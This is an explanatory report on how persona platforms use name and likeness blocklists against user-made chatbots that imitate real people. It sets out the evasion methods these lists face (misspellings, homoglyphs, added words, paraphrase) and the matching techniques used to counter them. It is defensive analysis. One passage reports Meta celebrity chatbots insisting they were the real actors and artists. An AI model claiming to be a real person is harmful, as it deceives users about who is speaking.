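# Can name and likeness blocklists stop user-made AI personas that imitate real people?

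## What AI personas are and what a blocklist checks

An AI persona is a chatbot character that a user creates by writing a name, a short description and an opening message, often adding a picture and a voice. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, uses this text to reply in character. Persona platforms let people build these characters and publish them for others to talk to. One of the largest is Character.AI, which has over 20 million active users and 18 million personas, according to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026).

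Many personas imitate real people, often without their consent. One defence is an identity blocklist, a list of protected people stored as names, faces or voices. The platform compares each new persona against this list. A user can try to evade it by misspelling the name, swapping in look-alike characters, adding words or describing the person without naming them. These methods seem easy, but it is unclear how often they work because few researchers have tested such lists on personas directly. Much of the useful evidence comes from related problems, especially imitation domain names.

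### The parts of a persona

Suppose a user wants a chatbot of Marla Quennell, an invented television baker. Character.AI requires the user to fill in only two fields, the name and the greeting, which is the message that opens each conversation. The optional text fields are a short tagline, which appears beside the name in listings, a longer description of traits, history and mannerisms, and a definition, which can hold anything else that shapes the character. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) gives the limits as 500 characters for the longer description and 32,000 for the definition. The user can also make an avatar and a distinct voice, according to the *Character.AI* guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. Other users can then phone the persona and hear it answer, according to Hwb's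 *Character.AI*, a Welsh Government guide for families.

Visitors see only part of this. A Character.AI listing shows the name and tagline, the overview page adds the description and the creator's username, and the chat window opens with the greeting. The definition is mainly for the model. Storychat, a smaller platform, tells its users that some fields are like an actor's script and others are like the playbill the audience gets.

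JanitorAI, another persona platform, lets users give a persona two names. *The Basics*, JanitorAI's guide to its creation page, describes a required name for the top of the persona's card and an optional one for use in the chat. Its example is a card titled "Retired Lawyer Next-Door" for a character called Dan Smith in conversation. A user could similarly title a card "TV Baker Next Door" and enter "Marla Quennell" as the chat name, and a check on the card title alone would find nothing. The model receives the text in the personality box, which holds most of what makes the character recognisable, but not the biography on the card.

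The amount of text a platform can inspect varies a good deal. Lee and Joseph collected about three million Character.AI pages between July 2024 and January 2025 and found long descriptions on 33% of personas and definitions on only 4%. If some creators hide their definitions from visitors, the true share with definitions is higher than 4%. Even so, a checker probably has little more than a name, a greeting and a picture for a typical persona. Kieserman and colleagues also found that many users put several characters, such as a family or a classroom, into a single chatbot, so the name field may not identify each character. For example, Quennell could be one of four judges in a persona called "The Baking Tent".

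### Where a check can run

The most obvious time to check a persona is at creation, when the user submits the fields. Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that Character.AI runs a basic keyword filter at that point, aimed at slurs and profanity. But the filter worked unevenly. They found a persona whose creator had described it as a paedophile, and it was still online several months after they reported it. Meta took a different approach with AI Studio, the persona builder it launched in July 2024 for Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. According to Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024), a persona for "Close Friends" or "Everyone" went into a review queue before it went live. A creator who chose "Only Me" did not have to publish, so a Quennell persona for private use could skip the queue.

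Edits need their own check, because a user could otherwise get approval for "Grandma's Baking Tips" and rename it the next day. Meta required fresh approval after an edit and kept the last published version running in the meantime. According to a notice Meta (2024) added to its launch announcement, people cannot create or edit AI characters in AI Studio from 10 August 2026, so this safeguard no longer has a purpose. Existing characters stay active, on newer models, and any imitation that passed the old review can now be checked only at the later points.

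One of those is search, where a platform can decline to return results for a protected name. It can also run an updated list over its whole catalogue, which matters when it adds a person to the list after imitations of them are online. Hiding a persona from search does not remove it. Character.AI lets creators make personas public (the default), unlisted or private, and users can reach a persona by direct link as well as by searching.

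During conversation, the platform can inspect what the persona writes. This is the only point at which it can catch a persona whose fields look innocent but which answers "Yes, it's really me, Marla" when a user asks. Reuters journalists tested celebrity chatbots on Meta's services for several weeks, and the bots often insisted that they were the real actors and artists, according to KSL's *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*. Character.AI tells users that it combines automated tools with human reviewers and builds content restrictions into its models, according to *Automated Moderation and Human Review Disclosure* from ConductAtlas, a service that archives platforms' terms.

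In the last step, Quennell, her agent or a fan reports the persona, and a member of staff may look at it. In late 2024, Character.AI told Harrison Dupré, for *Character.AI Confirms Mass Deletion of Fandom Characters, Says They’re Not Coming Back*, that its proactive moderation included "industry-standard and custom blocklists that are regularly updated", and that it would add a group of characters it had just removed to the custom lists. A complaint about one persona can therefore change what later users can create.

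However, the statement concerned fictional characters that had raised copyright problems. The company did not say whether its lists also include the names of real people, or how closely a submitted name must match a listed one to trigger the filter. JanitorAI tells users that it has no obligation to disclose its internal moderation standards. Outsiders therefore have to infer the matching rules from what the filters let through.

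### Whom the written rules protect

What counts as a failure depends on what the platform forbids, and platforms' rules differ. Character.AI's wording is the broadest. In the text that ConductAtlas' *Impersonation Prohibition* captured on 11 May 2026, the company forbids users to impersonate "public figures or private individuals", or to use anyone's name, likeness or persona "without permission or outside of permissible contexts". It does not define those contexts, so the creator of a Quennell persona can't know in advance whether parody or a history lesson would qualify.

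JanitorAI's policy is nearly the reverse. Its *Harassment* guideline, last edited on the same day in May 2026, permits personas of widely recognised celebrities but bars those of private people, influencers, streamers, sex workers and similar online personalities. The ban also covers these people's game avatars, the characters they play on roleplay servers, and the animated models that some streamers perform behind. JanitorAI bars any depiction of a real person under 18, however famous, even if the creator calls the persona an adult.

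Meta's rules are the hardest to establish because accounts of them differ. In August 2024 a Meta spokesperson told Bradley that users could not create AIs of living public figures without their permission (*Meta's new AI chatbots are already getting weird — and horny*). Futurism, a technology news site, gave a stricter summary of the AI Studio policies in early 2025, in which users could not create AIs of living people or of anyone who had died within the past 100 years. In August 2025 the Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the rules prohibited "direct impersonation" but allowed celebrity characters if Meta had labelled them as parodies. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that many of these characters carried the label but some did not. A labelled parody of a living singer would be allowed under the rule Stone described but not under Futurism's summary.

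Platforms also differ in how they treat the dead. Meta's 100-year line is a general rule that a reviewer could apply using birth and death records. JanitorAI excludes particular historical figures, including Nazi officials and Japanese wartime leaders, because of what they did rather than to protect their memory. On Cantina, a social app with user-made bots, the only test is consent. Cantina's *Community Guidelines and Policies* prohibits creators from impersonating real individuals without consent and holds them responsible for a bot's name, description, avatar and prompts.

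A list of famous names suits a platform that wants to keep celebrities out. On JanitorAI, it would mostly flag personas the company allows and miss the people the company protects, because private individuals and minor streamers aren't on any ready-made list. A platform may not learn that such a person needs protection until they complain.

### Name, likeness and deception

The rules respond to three separate concerns: that a persona uses someone's name, that it uses their likeness (face, voice or recognisable manner), and that it misleads users about who is speaking. A persona can raise some of these concerns without the others. "Marla Quennell (parody)", with a cartoon whisk for a picture, uses the name but probably fools nobody. "The Sunday Baker", with Quennell's photograph, uses her likeness but not her name. "Your Baking Friend" deceives users by claiming to be Quennell, although nothing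 in its name or picture is suspicious.

Platforms weigh these concerns differently. Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation*, which governs ordinary accounts, forbids accounts that people create or use to deceive others. YouTube's *Impersonation policy* includes a similar example, which bars channels from using a person's AI-generated likeness or voice to imply falsely that the person owns or authorises the content. JanitorAI, by contrast, prohibits a persona if a private person remains identifiable, even if it carries a disclaimer.

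A name list addresses the first concern, and a store of face or voice samples addresses likeness. Neither can measure deception, which depends on labels, context and what the persona writes in conversation. Name checks can also conflict with honest labeling. YouTube asks fan channels to declare themselves in the channel name or handle, and a persona creator who did the same would choose something like "Marla Quennell Fan Bot". A program that checks only the name can't distinguish this label from an imitation with extra words added.

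### Counting the errors

A check can flag a legitimate persona or person, which is a false positive, or let an imitation through, which is a false negative. Suppose users submit 100 personas, 20 of which are imitations that the platform forbids, and the check flags 15.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden imitations | 12 | 8 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Legitimate personas | 3 (false positives) | 77 | 80 |
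| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Recall is the share of imitations that the check catches, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged personas that are imitations, here 12 of 15, or 80%. A platform can usually raise one if it accepts a lower value for the other. If it flagged all 100 personas, recall would rise to 100% and precision would fall to 20%.

The three false positives might be a fan bot that the rules allow, a persona that a different Marla Quennell made of herself, and an original character called Carla Quennell. Image checks also produce false positives. AI Studios, a video-avatar service unrelated to Meta's product, blocks celebrity likenesses and invites customers flagged by mistake to contact support, because they may simply resemble someone famous.

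Both measures depend on the platform's rules as well as the software. Blocking the same celebrity persona can be a correct catch on Cantina and a false positive on JanitorAI, so a recall figure from one platform can't be applied to another without checking what each forbids.

### Four evasions, and why domain names are relevant

The simplest blocklist uses exact matching, so it triggers only when the submitted name is the same as a listed name after clean-up such as lower-casing. Four kinds of change to the name get past it.

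- **Misspelling.** "Marla Quenell" lacks one letter. Readers will hardly notice.
- **Homoglyph.** "Mаrla Quennell" with a Cyrillic "а" looks the same on most screens, but the computer stores a different character.
- **Added words.** "Chef Marla Quennell" contains the whole name, correctly spelled, and still does not equal it.
- **Paraphrase.** "Queen of the Sunday Bake" evokes her through facts, appearance, phrases or manner, with no name to compare.

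Platforms know about some of these tricks. JanitorAI explicitly covers "slight name changes", and an earlier version of YouTube's *Impersonation policy* gave as examples a channel name with an inserted space and one with a zero in place of the letter O. These tricks are harder to detect than to forbid. Fuzzy matching, which flags names close enough to a listed one, should catch "Quenell", but it may also catch Carla. Catching added words requires a rule that looks for the listed name inside a longer one. Comparing names doesn't help against paraphrase, so the platform has to examine the rest of the text, the picture or the voice. After Character.AI's removals, Harrison Dupré found added words in bot names such as "Husband Snape" and paraphrase in references to Harry Potter as "the boy who lived".

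People who register imitation web addresses have used the same methods for much longer. Typosquatting is registering a misspelled version of a known name to profit from the confusion, and combosquatting is registering the correctly spelled name with other words attached. Researchers can count these domains in public records and study legal decisions under the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), in which panels decide whether a holder must give up a domain. Persona platforms offer no comparably large body of evidence.

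The comparison is limited because domain names must be unique, while persona names can repeat. Once the real Quennell owns her address, an imitator has to alter it. On a persona platform, an imitator can use her exact name unless a blocklist effectively stops exact matches. Domain records can therefore indicate which alterations people think of when the plain name is unavailable, but not how many persona creators would bother to make them.

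A persona can also contain much more material than a domain name, which is one short string. It can have a greeting, thousands of characters of description, a face and a voice. A checker that reads all of it may recognise Quennell in "Chef M" from the name of her programme, but it may also wrongly flag a passing mention of her as an imitation. The extra material also helps the creator, who can include Quennell's whole biography under a name that matches nothing on the list.

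## How names are matched, and how errors add up

A program that checks a persona's name usually cleans up the text, measures how close the result is to each name on the list, and flags the persona if a score passes a set threshold. Banks similarly check customers against lists of people under government sanctions, and researchers have measured how well that works. The parallel is imperfect because a bank customer normally gives a legal name and a date of birth, while a persona creator can type anything.

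Suppose a platform wants to protect Taylor Swift, one of the celebrities Reuters found imitated on Meta's services. In lower case and without the space, her name is "taylorswift", which has 11 letters. Four users try to get past the check:

- "Tailor Swift" is a misspelling.
- "Tаylor Swift" has a Cyrillic "а" as its second letter.
- "Taylor Swift Bestie" adds a word.
- "The Eras Tour Singer" refers to her concert tour and leaves out her name.

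### Cleaning up the text

Computers store text as numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. Some text has more than one valid encoding. For example, the "é" in Beyoncé can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent, and a program that compares the numbers will treat the two versions as different names. Normalisation converts equivalent encodings to one form so that they match.

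*Data interference* (2025) describes the two kinds of equivalence that Unicode recognises. Canonically equivalent characters should always look and behave the same, like the two versions of "é". Compatibility equivalents share an abstract meaning but can look different, like a plain "T" and a bold mathematical "T". The Unicode Consortium uses these equivalences to define four normalisation forms. NFD splits letters from their accents, and NFC joins them again. NFKD and NFKC do the same but also replace styled characters with plain ones. A user who writes "Taylor Swift" in mathematical bold letters therefore gets past a blocklist that normalises names with NFC, but not one that uses NFKC.

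Neither form changes the Cyrillic "а", because Unicode treats it as a separate letter, not a styled Latin one. *Stringalign* (2026), a paper on software for comparing transcriptions, notes that no normalisation form maps such look-alikes to the same code.

The program can then convert everything to lower case and remove accents, spaces and punctuation. This turns "T.a.y.l.o.r S-w-i-f-t" into "taylorswift". But removing spaces also joins unrelated words. "Jo Taylor, Swiftwater Guide" becomes "jotaylorswiftwaterguide", which contains the singer's whole name. A well-designed checker would also keep a copy with the words separate. All four users' names still differ from the listed one at this point.

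### Look-alike characters

The standard method for homoglyphs is in Unicode Technical Standard 39, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026). It converts each string into a "skeleton", and two strings count as confusable if their skeletons are identical. For ordinary left-to-right text the procedure has four steps:

1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Delete characters that normally have no visible form, such as the zero-width joiner.
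3. Replace each remaining character with its "prototype" from a published table of look-alikes. Cyrillic "а" becomes Latin "a", and "œ" becomes "o" followed by "e".
4. Apply NFD again.

The Cyrillic version of "Taylor Swift" now has the same skeleton as the real name, so an exact match on skeletons catches it. A simpler rule that rejects any name mixing alphabets would catch it too, but that rule misses look-alikes written entirely in one foreign alphabet. The standard's example is "ѕсоре", which looks like the English word "scope" but is entirely Cyrillic. Skeletons catch both kinds, but according to the standard, they can also match too much. If A resembles B and B resembles C, the method treats A and C as look-alikes even when they are easy to tell apart.

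The order of the steps affects which names match. The table maps a capital "I" to a lower-case "l", since many fonts draw them almost identically. If a user writes "TayIor Swift" with a capital "I" in place of the "l", a program that lower-cases first gets "tayiorswift" and finds no exact match. Applying the table first catches this substitution but also turns an ordinary "TAYLOR SWIFT" into "taylorswlft", so the program has to try both orders.

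A similar problem affects 31 characters that NFKC and the look-alike table convert differently, according to *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, an analysis by the software developer paultendo. One is "ſ", the long s of eighteenth-century printing, which NFKC turns into "s" and the table turns into "f" because the two look alike. "Taylor ſwift" matches the listed name if NFKC runs first, but becomes "taylorfwift" if NFKC doesn't run. Existing software varies in how it handles this. One Python library looks up each character in the table without any normalisation, according to paultendo's *confusable detection without nfkc*.

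The table is also incomplete. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo compared images of 12,555 characters missing from the table with images of Latin letters and digits. The 793 in the title scored at least 0.7 for image similarity, where 1 means identical. Of these, 143 resembled "l", 125 "i" and 62 "t", all of which occur in "taylorswift". Most are probably poor disguises, since only 21 scored 0.95 or higher and the score is based on pixels, not readers' judgments. A platform could block many of them by allowing only characters that the Unicode standard lists as in common modern use, but users would have fewer ways to decorate their names.

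### Counting edits

"Tailor Swift" has no unusual characters, so the program needs a measure of similarity. The most familiar is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions that turns one string into another. "Tailorswift" is one substitution away from "taylorswift". To compare names of different lengths, programs often convert the distance to a percentage:

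similarity = 1 − (edits ÷ length of the longer string)

One edit on 11 letters gives 1 − 1/11, or 91%.

The number of possible misspellings grows quickly with each edit. A single edit using only the 26 unaccented letters can turn "taylorswift" into 587 other strings. Of these, 11 come from deleting a letter, 275 from substituting one, and 301 from inserting one (12 positions times 26 letters, minus 11 duplicates). Roughly 160,000 strings are two edits away. Norvig, in *How to Write a Spelling Corrector*, reports 90,902 within two edits of a shorter word. Few of these would occur to an imitator, but a platform can't easily predict which ones.

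The program calculates the distance when a name arrives, so it doesn't have to store every variant. It fills in a grid with one string along the top and the other down the side. Each cell holds the fewest edits needed to turn the first part of one string into the first part of the other, which the program works out from three neighbouring cells. Repeating this for every stored string takes a great deal of computation, according to the Stanford NLP Group's textbook. Large systems therefore use an index to find stored names that share short runs of letters with the new one, and calculate the full distance only for those.

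Edit distance also helps with homoglyphs that the table lacks, because each one counts as only one substitution. It works much less well when words are added or reordered. "Taylorswiftbestie" is six insertions away from "Taylor Swift", which gives 65% similarity, and "Swift Taylor" is ten edits away although it contains the same words.

Comparing whole words solves part of this. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), describes two common methods. Token sort puts the words of each name in alphabetical order before comparing them, so "Swift Taylor" matches "Taylor Swift" at 100%. Token set separates the words that the names share from the rest and takes the best score, so "Taylor Swift Bestie" also scores 100%, but so does an unrelated name like "Taylor the Swift Courier".

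A user can also combine tricks. "Tailor Swift Bestie" keeps only one of the listed words intact, which weakens token set matching, and adds an extra word, which weakens edit distance matching. The program can still find the name by removing the spaces and checking every 11-letter stretch, since one of them, "tailorswift", is a single edit from the listed name. But this adds many comparisons, and each is another chance to match an innocent name.

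### Jaro-Winkler similarity

Jaro-Winkler similarity works better than a plain count of edits for matching personal names that contain typing mistakes. The US Census Bureau used string comparators of this kind to match records from a survey that followed the 1990 census, as Winkler described in *String Comparator Metrics and Enhanced Decision Rules in the Fellegi-Sunter Model*.

The calculation starts with the number of matching letters, *m*. Two identical letters match if they are in roughly the same place, meaning that their positions differ by less than half the length of the longer string. Then *t* is half the number of matching letters that appear in a different order. For strings of lengths *a* and *b*, the Jaro score is:

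J = ⅓ × (m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m)

Winkler's adjustment rewards names that begin alike. With *p* as the number of identical opening letters, up to four, the usual version is:

JW = J + 0.1 × p × (1 − J)

For "tailorswift", ten letters match in order, so J is 0.94. The shared opening "ta" raises the final score to 0.95. "Taylorswfit", with two neighbouring letters swapped, scores 0.98, although edit distance counts the swap as two edits.

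Because Jaro-Winkler gives extra weight to the start of a name, the score depends on where a user puts an added word. "Taylorswiftbestie" scores 0.93, but "bestietaylorswift" scores only about 0.7. An imitator who discovered this could move the extra word to the front, so Jaro-Winkler can't replace a search for listed names inside longer ones.

### Codes for sounds

Phonetic codes give the same label to names that sound alike. The best known, Soundex, keeps the first letter of a word, drops the vowels along with "h", "w" and "y", and replaces the other consonants with digits that stand for groups of similar sounds. It keeps three digits, adding zeros if there are fewer. Taylor becomes T460, because "l" is 4 and "r" is 6, and Swift becomes S130.

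"Tailor" also becomes T460, so the misspelling matches. But so do "Tyler" and "Teller", and "Shift" has the same code as "Swift". The method also depends heavily on the first letter. "Taylor Zwift" sounds nearly the same as the original, but its surname becomes Z130. Later codes are meant to correct some of these problems, often for particular groups of names. Statistics Canada's *An Overview of the Issues Related to the use of Personal Identifiers* (2000) gives the rules for several, including the Daitch-Mokotoff version of Soundex.

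Programs often combine sound codes with other measures. According to Allen and Hatfield, the US Treasury's sanctions search tool uses edit distance, Jaro-Winkler and a phonetic algorithm. *A Comparison of Personal Name Matching* (Christen, 2006) divides the techniques into phonetic encoding, pattern matching and combinations of the two.

### Transliterations, nicknames and stage names

Some legitimate versions of a name differ more from the listed spelling than a careless misspelling does. A Russian speaker may write Taylor Swift as "Тейлор Свифт". The skeleton doesn't help, because it compares letters by shape and this spelling is based on sound. Converted back into Latin letters, the name can come out as "Teylor Svift", two substitutions from the original. The similarity is then 82%, so a threshold of 85% would miss it.

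In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) measured how much such spellings affect matching. He created 1,200 fictional bank customers from people on British and EU sanctions lists, changed their names in six ways, and ran a token-set check with a threshold of 85. The figures show how many customers triggered an alert for the right person.

| Version of the name | Fuzzy matching | With embeddings added |
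|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 100% | 100% |
| Alias recorded on the list | 100% | 100% |
| Changed word order or missing part | 100% | 100% |
| One or two typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| Latin spelling of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic name | 69% | 74% |

The check found almost everyone despite typing errors, but it missed nearly a third of the people when their names had ordinary Turkish spellings, such as "Abdurrahman" for "Abd al-Rahman". Huyut generated the variants by rule, and nobody in the test was trying to get past the check. A platform should therefore expect a rate lower than the 99% for typing errors when users can try again after each rejection.

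The result for aliases was perfect because the lists already contained them and the program compared each customer with every recorded name. A platform likewise has to store nicknames and stage names separately, and add new ones as fans invent them. "T-Swizzle" is too different from "taylorswift" to match at any sensible threshold, and "Lady Gaga" has no useful resemblance to Stefani Germanotta, the singer's legal name. The platform would probably have to ask private people which nicknames their friends use.

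### Comparing meaning

No measure of spelling can identify "The Eras Tour Singer". One alternative is a text embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model produces to represent the meaning of a text. Programs usually compare two embeddings, u and v, by their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

The result is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. A platform could store a short biography of Swift and compare it with the persona's name, greeting and description. "The Eras Tour Singer" should score high, but so might "Stadium Pop Star", which could be an original character.

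Huyut's embeddings brought modest gains, as the second column of the table shows, but they compared names only with other names, not with descriptions. They helped most with Cyrillic names, where the list often held the original spelling. They also produced extra alerts. Huyut set the threshold to allow an average of at most one embedding-only alert per ten ordinary customers in a pilot. Under that limit, a million new personas would produce up to 100,000 extra alerts.

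A platform can also ask a language model whether two names refer to the same person. Allen and Hatfield tried this with organisation names and street addresses. The larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found about 11% more of the true matches. But they excluded the names of individuals because the sanctions lists contain many phonetic transliterations, which also cause trouble on persona platforms.

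*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) did include people, using pairs of records that professional analysts had already judged. An established rule-based matcher had 99.4% recall and 84.5% precision, while GPT-4o, now an old model, had 99.1% recall and 98.8% precision. Many of the models' remaining errors involved names in different scripts. The researchers did not test deliberate evasion, and the records often contained birth dates or identity numbers that a persona would not have.

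Language models can also dismiss a correct match. In Huyut's experiment, 1,653 innocent customers triggered alerts. The model gemma-4-31b passed only 7 of them to a senior investigator, compared with 298 for a fixed rule. But it also cleared 1.5% of the sanctioned customers it should have passed on, often because it treated a typing error or a change in word order as a different name. OpenSanctions, which combines sanctions lists from many countries, describes a precaution in *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026). It uses one model to judge a possible match and another to look for reasons to distrust the decision. If the models disagree, a person decides.

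Speed is another constraint. In Allen and Hatfield's tests, fuzzy methods made 400 comparisons in about seven milliseconds, while large language models took about three minutes. At those rates, checking one persona against 10,000 names would take less than a fifth of a second with fuzzy matching and 75 minutes with a language model. The researchers therefore proposed a cascade that accepts exact matches and pairs with a fuzzy score above 98, rejects pairs that score below 45, and sends only the rest to the language model. This cut the running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy.

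That cascade catches misspellings better than descriptions. "The Eras Tour Singer" may get too low a fuzzy score to reach the model. To catch descriptions, a platform could instead give the model the whole persona and ask whom it depicts, which takes one request per persona rather than one per listed name.

The steps that catch each version of the example are as follows.

| Submitted name | Edits from "taylorswift" after clean-up and skeleton | What catches it |
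|---|---|---|
| Tailor Swift | 1 | Edit distance, Jaro-Winkler or Soundex |
| Tаylor Swift (Cyrillic "а") | 0 | The skeleton |
| Taylor Swift Bestie | 6 | A search for the listed name inside longer ones |
| Teylor Svift | 2 | A stored transliteration or a looser threshold |
| The Eras Tour Singer | Not meaningful | Possibly embeddings or a language model |

### Why one threshold does not suit every name

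A percentage threshold permits different numbers of edits in short and long names. Here are the scores after one, two or three substitutions.

| Listed name | Letters | One edit | Two edits | Three edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cher | 4 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Taylor Swift | 11 | 91% | 82% | 73% |
| Benedict Cumberbatch | 19 | 95% | 89% | 84% |

At an 85% threshold, the check would allow two wrong letters in Benedict Cumberbatch, one in Taylor Swift and none in Cher. If the platform lowered the threshold to 75% to catch misspellings of Cher, it would also flag every persona called "Chef". Searching inside longer names would add more false matches, because "cher" appears in "teacher". A 75% threshold might be reasonable for Benedict Cumberbatch, though, since very few unrelated names come within four letters of his.

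A name's rarity matters as well as its length. "James Brown" has ten letters, almost as many as "taylorswift", but many people share the name with the late soul singer, so even a perfect match is weak evidence that a persona imitates him. Smith and colleagues give an example from a Pakistani list of banned persons, where two men called Khalid Mehmood had different fathers and identity numbers. The rule-based matcher gave the pair a match score of 0.98 out of 1.

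Statisticians deal with this using a standard method that Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. They divide the probability that two records agree if they belong to the same person by the probability that they agree if they belong to different people. If the name always agrees for the same person, a name held by one person in a thousand gives a ratio of 1,000, while one held by one in a million gives a ratio of a million, which is much stronger evidence of a match. *Frequency-Based Matching in Fellegi-Sunter Model of Record Linkage* (Winkler, 2000) extended the techniques for taking such frequencies into account.

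A platform could use the same idea to set its thresholds. It might allow several edits for a long, rare name, and require an exact match plus a supporting picture or description for a short or common one. The choice of matching method matters too, since *A Comparison of Techniques for Name Matching* found that no single technique performs best in all situations.

When Allen and Hatfield raised the threshold from 80 to 95, the fuzzy methods' precision increased and their recall fell sharply. The change affected language models less, because most of their scores were close to 0 or 100.

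### What happens with a million personas

Small error rates can produce many errors on a large platform. Suppose each name on the list matches one in a million innocent personas. With 10,000 protected names, the list would flag about 1% of innocent personas. With 100,000 names, it would flag nearly 10%.

Misses also accumulate when several steps must each flag a persona before the platform blocks it, because a later step can't recover someone an earlier one missed. In Huyut's experiment, fuzzy matching raised the right alert for 93.1% of the sanctioned customers, and gemma-4-31b correctly forwarded 98.5% of those alerts. Together they caught about 92% of the sanctioned customers.

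Suppose 2% of a million new personas are forbidden imitations, and the check catches 90% of those imitations and wrongly flags 1% of the other personas. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements from any platform.

- There are 20,000 imitations, and the check catches 18,000.
- There are 980,000 legitimate personas, and the check flags 9,800.
- Precision is 18,000 ÷ 27,800, or about 65%.

If only 0.2% of the personas are imitations, the same check catches 1,800 of them and wrongly flags 9,980 other personas. Precision drops to about 15%, so roughly six of every seven flags are mistakes.

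This is also a reason for caution with published precision figures. In the data from Smith and colleagues, 77% of the pairs were true matches. The rule-based matcher reached 84.5% precision even though it wrongly matched about 62% of the other pairs. With the same error rates and only 2% true matches, its precision would be about 3%. The 3% figure is too low as a forecast for a persona platform, because an earlier filter had removed the easy non-matches from the data, but the 84.5% figure can't be applied to one either.

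The check catches fewer imitations once creators learn how it works. Suppose it catches 90% of imitations that use a recognisable name and 10% of those that only describe the person. If half the imitators switch to descriptions, overall recall falls to 50%. If seven in eight switch, it falls to 20%. The legitimate personas haven't changed, so the check still wrongly flags 9,800 of them when 2% of personas are imitations.

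| Recall | Imitations caught | Imitations missed | Precision if 2% are imitations | Precision if 0.2% are imitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18,000 | 2,000 | 65% | 15% |
| 50% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 51% | 9% |
| 20% | 4,000 | 16,000 | 29% | 4% |

The counts of imitations caught and missed assume the 2% share. At that share, total flags fall from 27,800 to 13,800 as creators adapt. A platform that watched only this total might conclude that imitation had halved, even though the number of imitations was unchanged and eight times as many were getting through.

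Loosening the threshold would help little, because most of the missed personas no longer contain a name to match. Suppose the platform accepts a 3% false positive rate and recall rises from 20% to 25%. The platform would catch another 1,000 imitations but wrongly flag another 19,600 legitimate personas, and precision would fall from 29% to about 15%.

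## Measurements of look-alike domain names

Public records show which web addresses people have registered, so researchers can count millions of imitations of well-known names. Most studies start with a list of popular sites, search the records for similar names, and then visit the pages to see what they do. The results depend heavily on which names a study treats as similar and what it counts as abuse. *The Landscape of Domain Name Typosquatting* (2016) lists two studies that each started with about 1.9 million possible misspellings. One reported a share of 7% in 2007, and the other reported 49% in 2010.

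A persona platform would want to know what share of look-alike domain names are abusive, which indicates the precision of matching on names alone, and what share of abusive sites have look-alike names, which indicates recall. Researchers have measured the first far more often than the second.

### Misspelled names

Someone who leaves out a letter in "facebook" may land on a typosquatter's page, which usually shows adverts. In *Seven Months' Worth of Mistakes* (2015), Agten, Joosen and colleagues tracked such pages for the 500 most popular websites from April to October 2013. Their software generated every name that one of five typing slips could produce: forgetting the dot after "www", dropping a letter, doubling a letter, swapping two adjacent letters, or hitting a neighbouring key. Of these 28,179 names, 17,172 (61%) led to a web page at some point. The software visited them daily, and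 the researchers spent about two and a half months of working time sorting the pages by hand.

The researchers classed 13,526 of the live domains, or 79%, as malicious, but their definition included pages that only showed adverts or offered the domain for sale. Advert pages made up about half of everything they collected, and scams made up 2.4%. About 5% of the pages had legitimate content and just happened to have a similar name, and another 5% showed the real site or led to it. The researchers found no phishing pages (copies of a site that steal passwords or other details) aimed at the three banks in the sample.

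This kind of matching is easier for famous sites. Szurdi, Kocso and colleagues (2014) also studied less popular ones in *The Long “Taile” of Typosquatting Domain Names*. They searched the full list of about 106 million .com domains from March 2013 for names one edit away from any of 488,113 .com sites among the million most visited. They counted a swap of two neighbouring letters as one edit and left out target names shorter than five characters. They found about 4.7 million registered names, only 6.8% of which resembled one of the 10,000 most popular .com sites.

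The researchers then inspected 4,000 of these names by hand. Most of those close to a top-10,000 site were typo domains, but for less popular sites the share fell to about half. The others had unrelated content, or were unreachable and impossible to judge. Earlier researchers had often treated every name one edit away as typosquatting, which worked fairly well for famous sites but produced very many false positives for obscure ones. Names of people probably follow the same pattern. A persona called "Tailor Swift" almost certainly refers to the singer, but a persona one letter away from a private person's name is more likely to be a coincidence.

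Not all of the "true" typo domains in this study were abusive. Some were empty placeholder pages, and others were misspellings that brands had registered to protect themselves. Szurdi and colleagues also checked the 4.7 million names against Google Safe Browsing, the list behind many browser warnings. It had flagged 0.37% of them for malicious software and less than 0.01% for phishing. The rate for malicious software was higher among the popular sites themselves, at 1.9%.

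Other measurements also suggest the usual harm is small. Khan, Huo and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the typical user lost 1.3 seconds by landing on a typosquatted site. In a 2017 study of email, Szurdi and Christin wrote that typosquatted websites rarely pose a great risk to individuals, but misdirected email could be worse. They registered 76 misspelled domains and received millions of emails in about seven months, most of them spam.

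### Homoglyph domains

In *Cutting through the Confusion* (2006), Holgers, Watson and Gribble measured how many look-alike domains existed and whether anyone visited them. They recorded the web traffic of a university computer science department for nine days, during which 828 computers contacted 3,425 domain names. For each name, they replaced up to three characters with look-alikes from a Unicode list and checked whether anyone had registered the result.

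Researchers found 399 registered look-alikes, which imitated 298 of the sites they checked. Nobody in the department had visited any of them. Most showed adverts. A few copied the real site, but these were parodies or warnings about look-alike addresses, and none asked for sensitive information. Only 12% of the look-alikes used characters from outside the basic Latin alphabet. The rest swapped one basic Latin character for another, such as "i" for "l" in "paypai".

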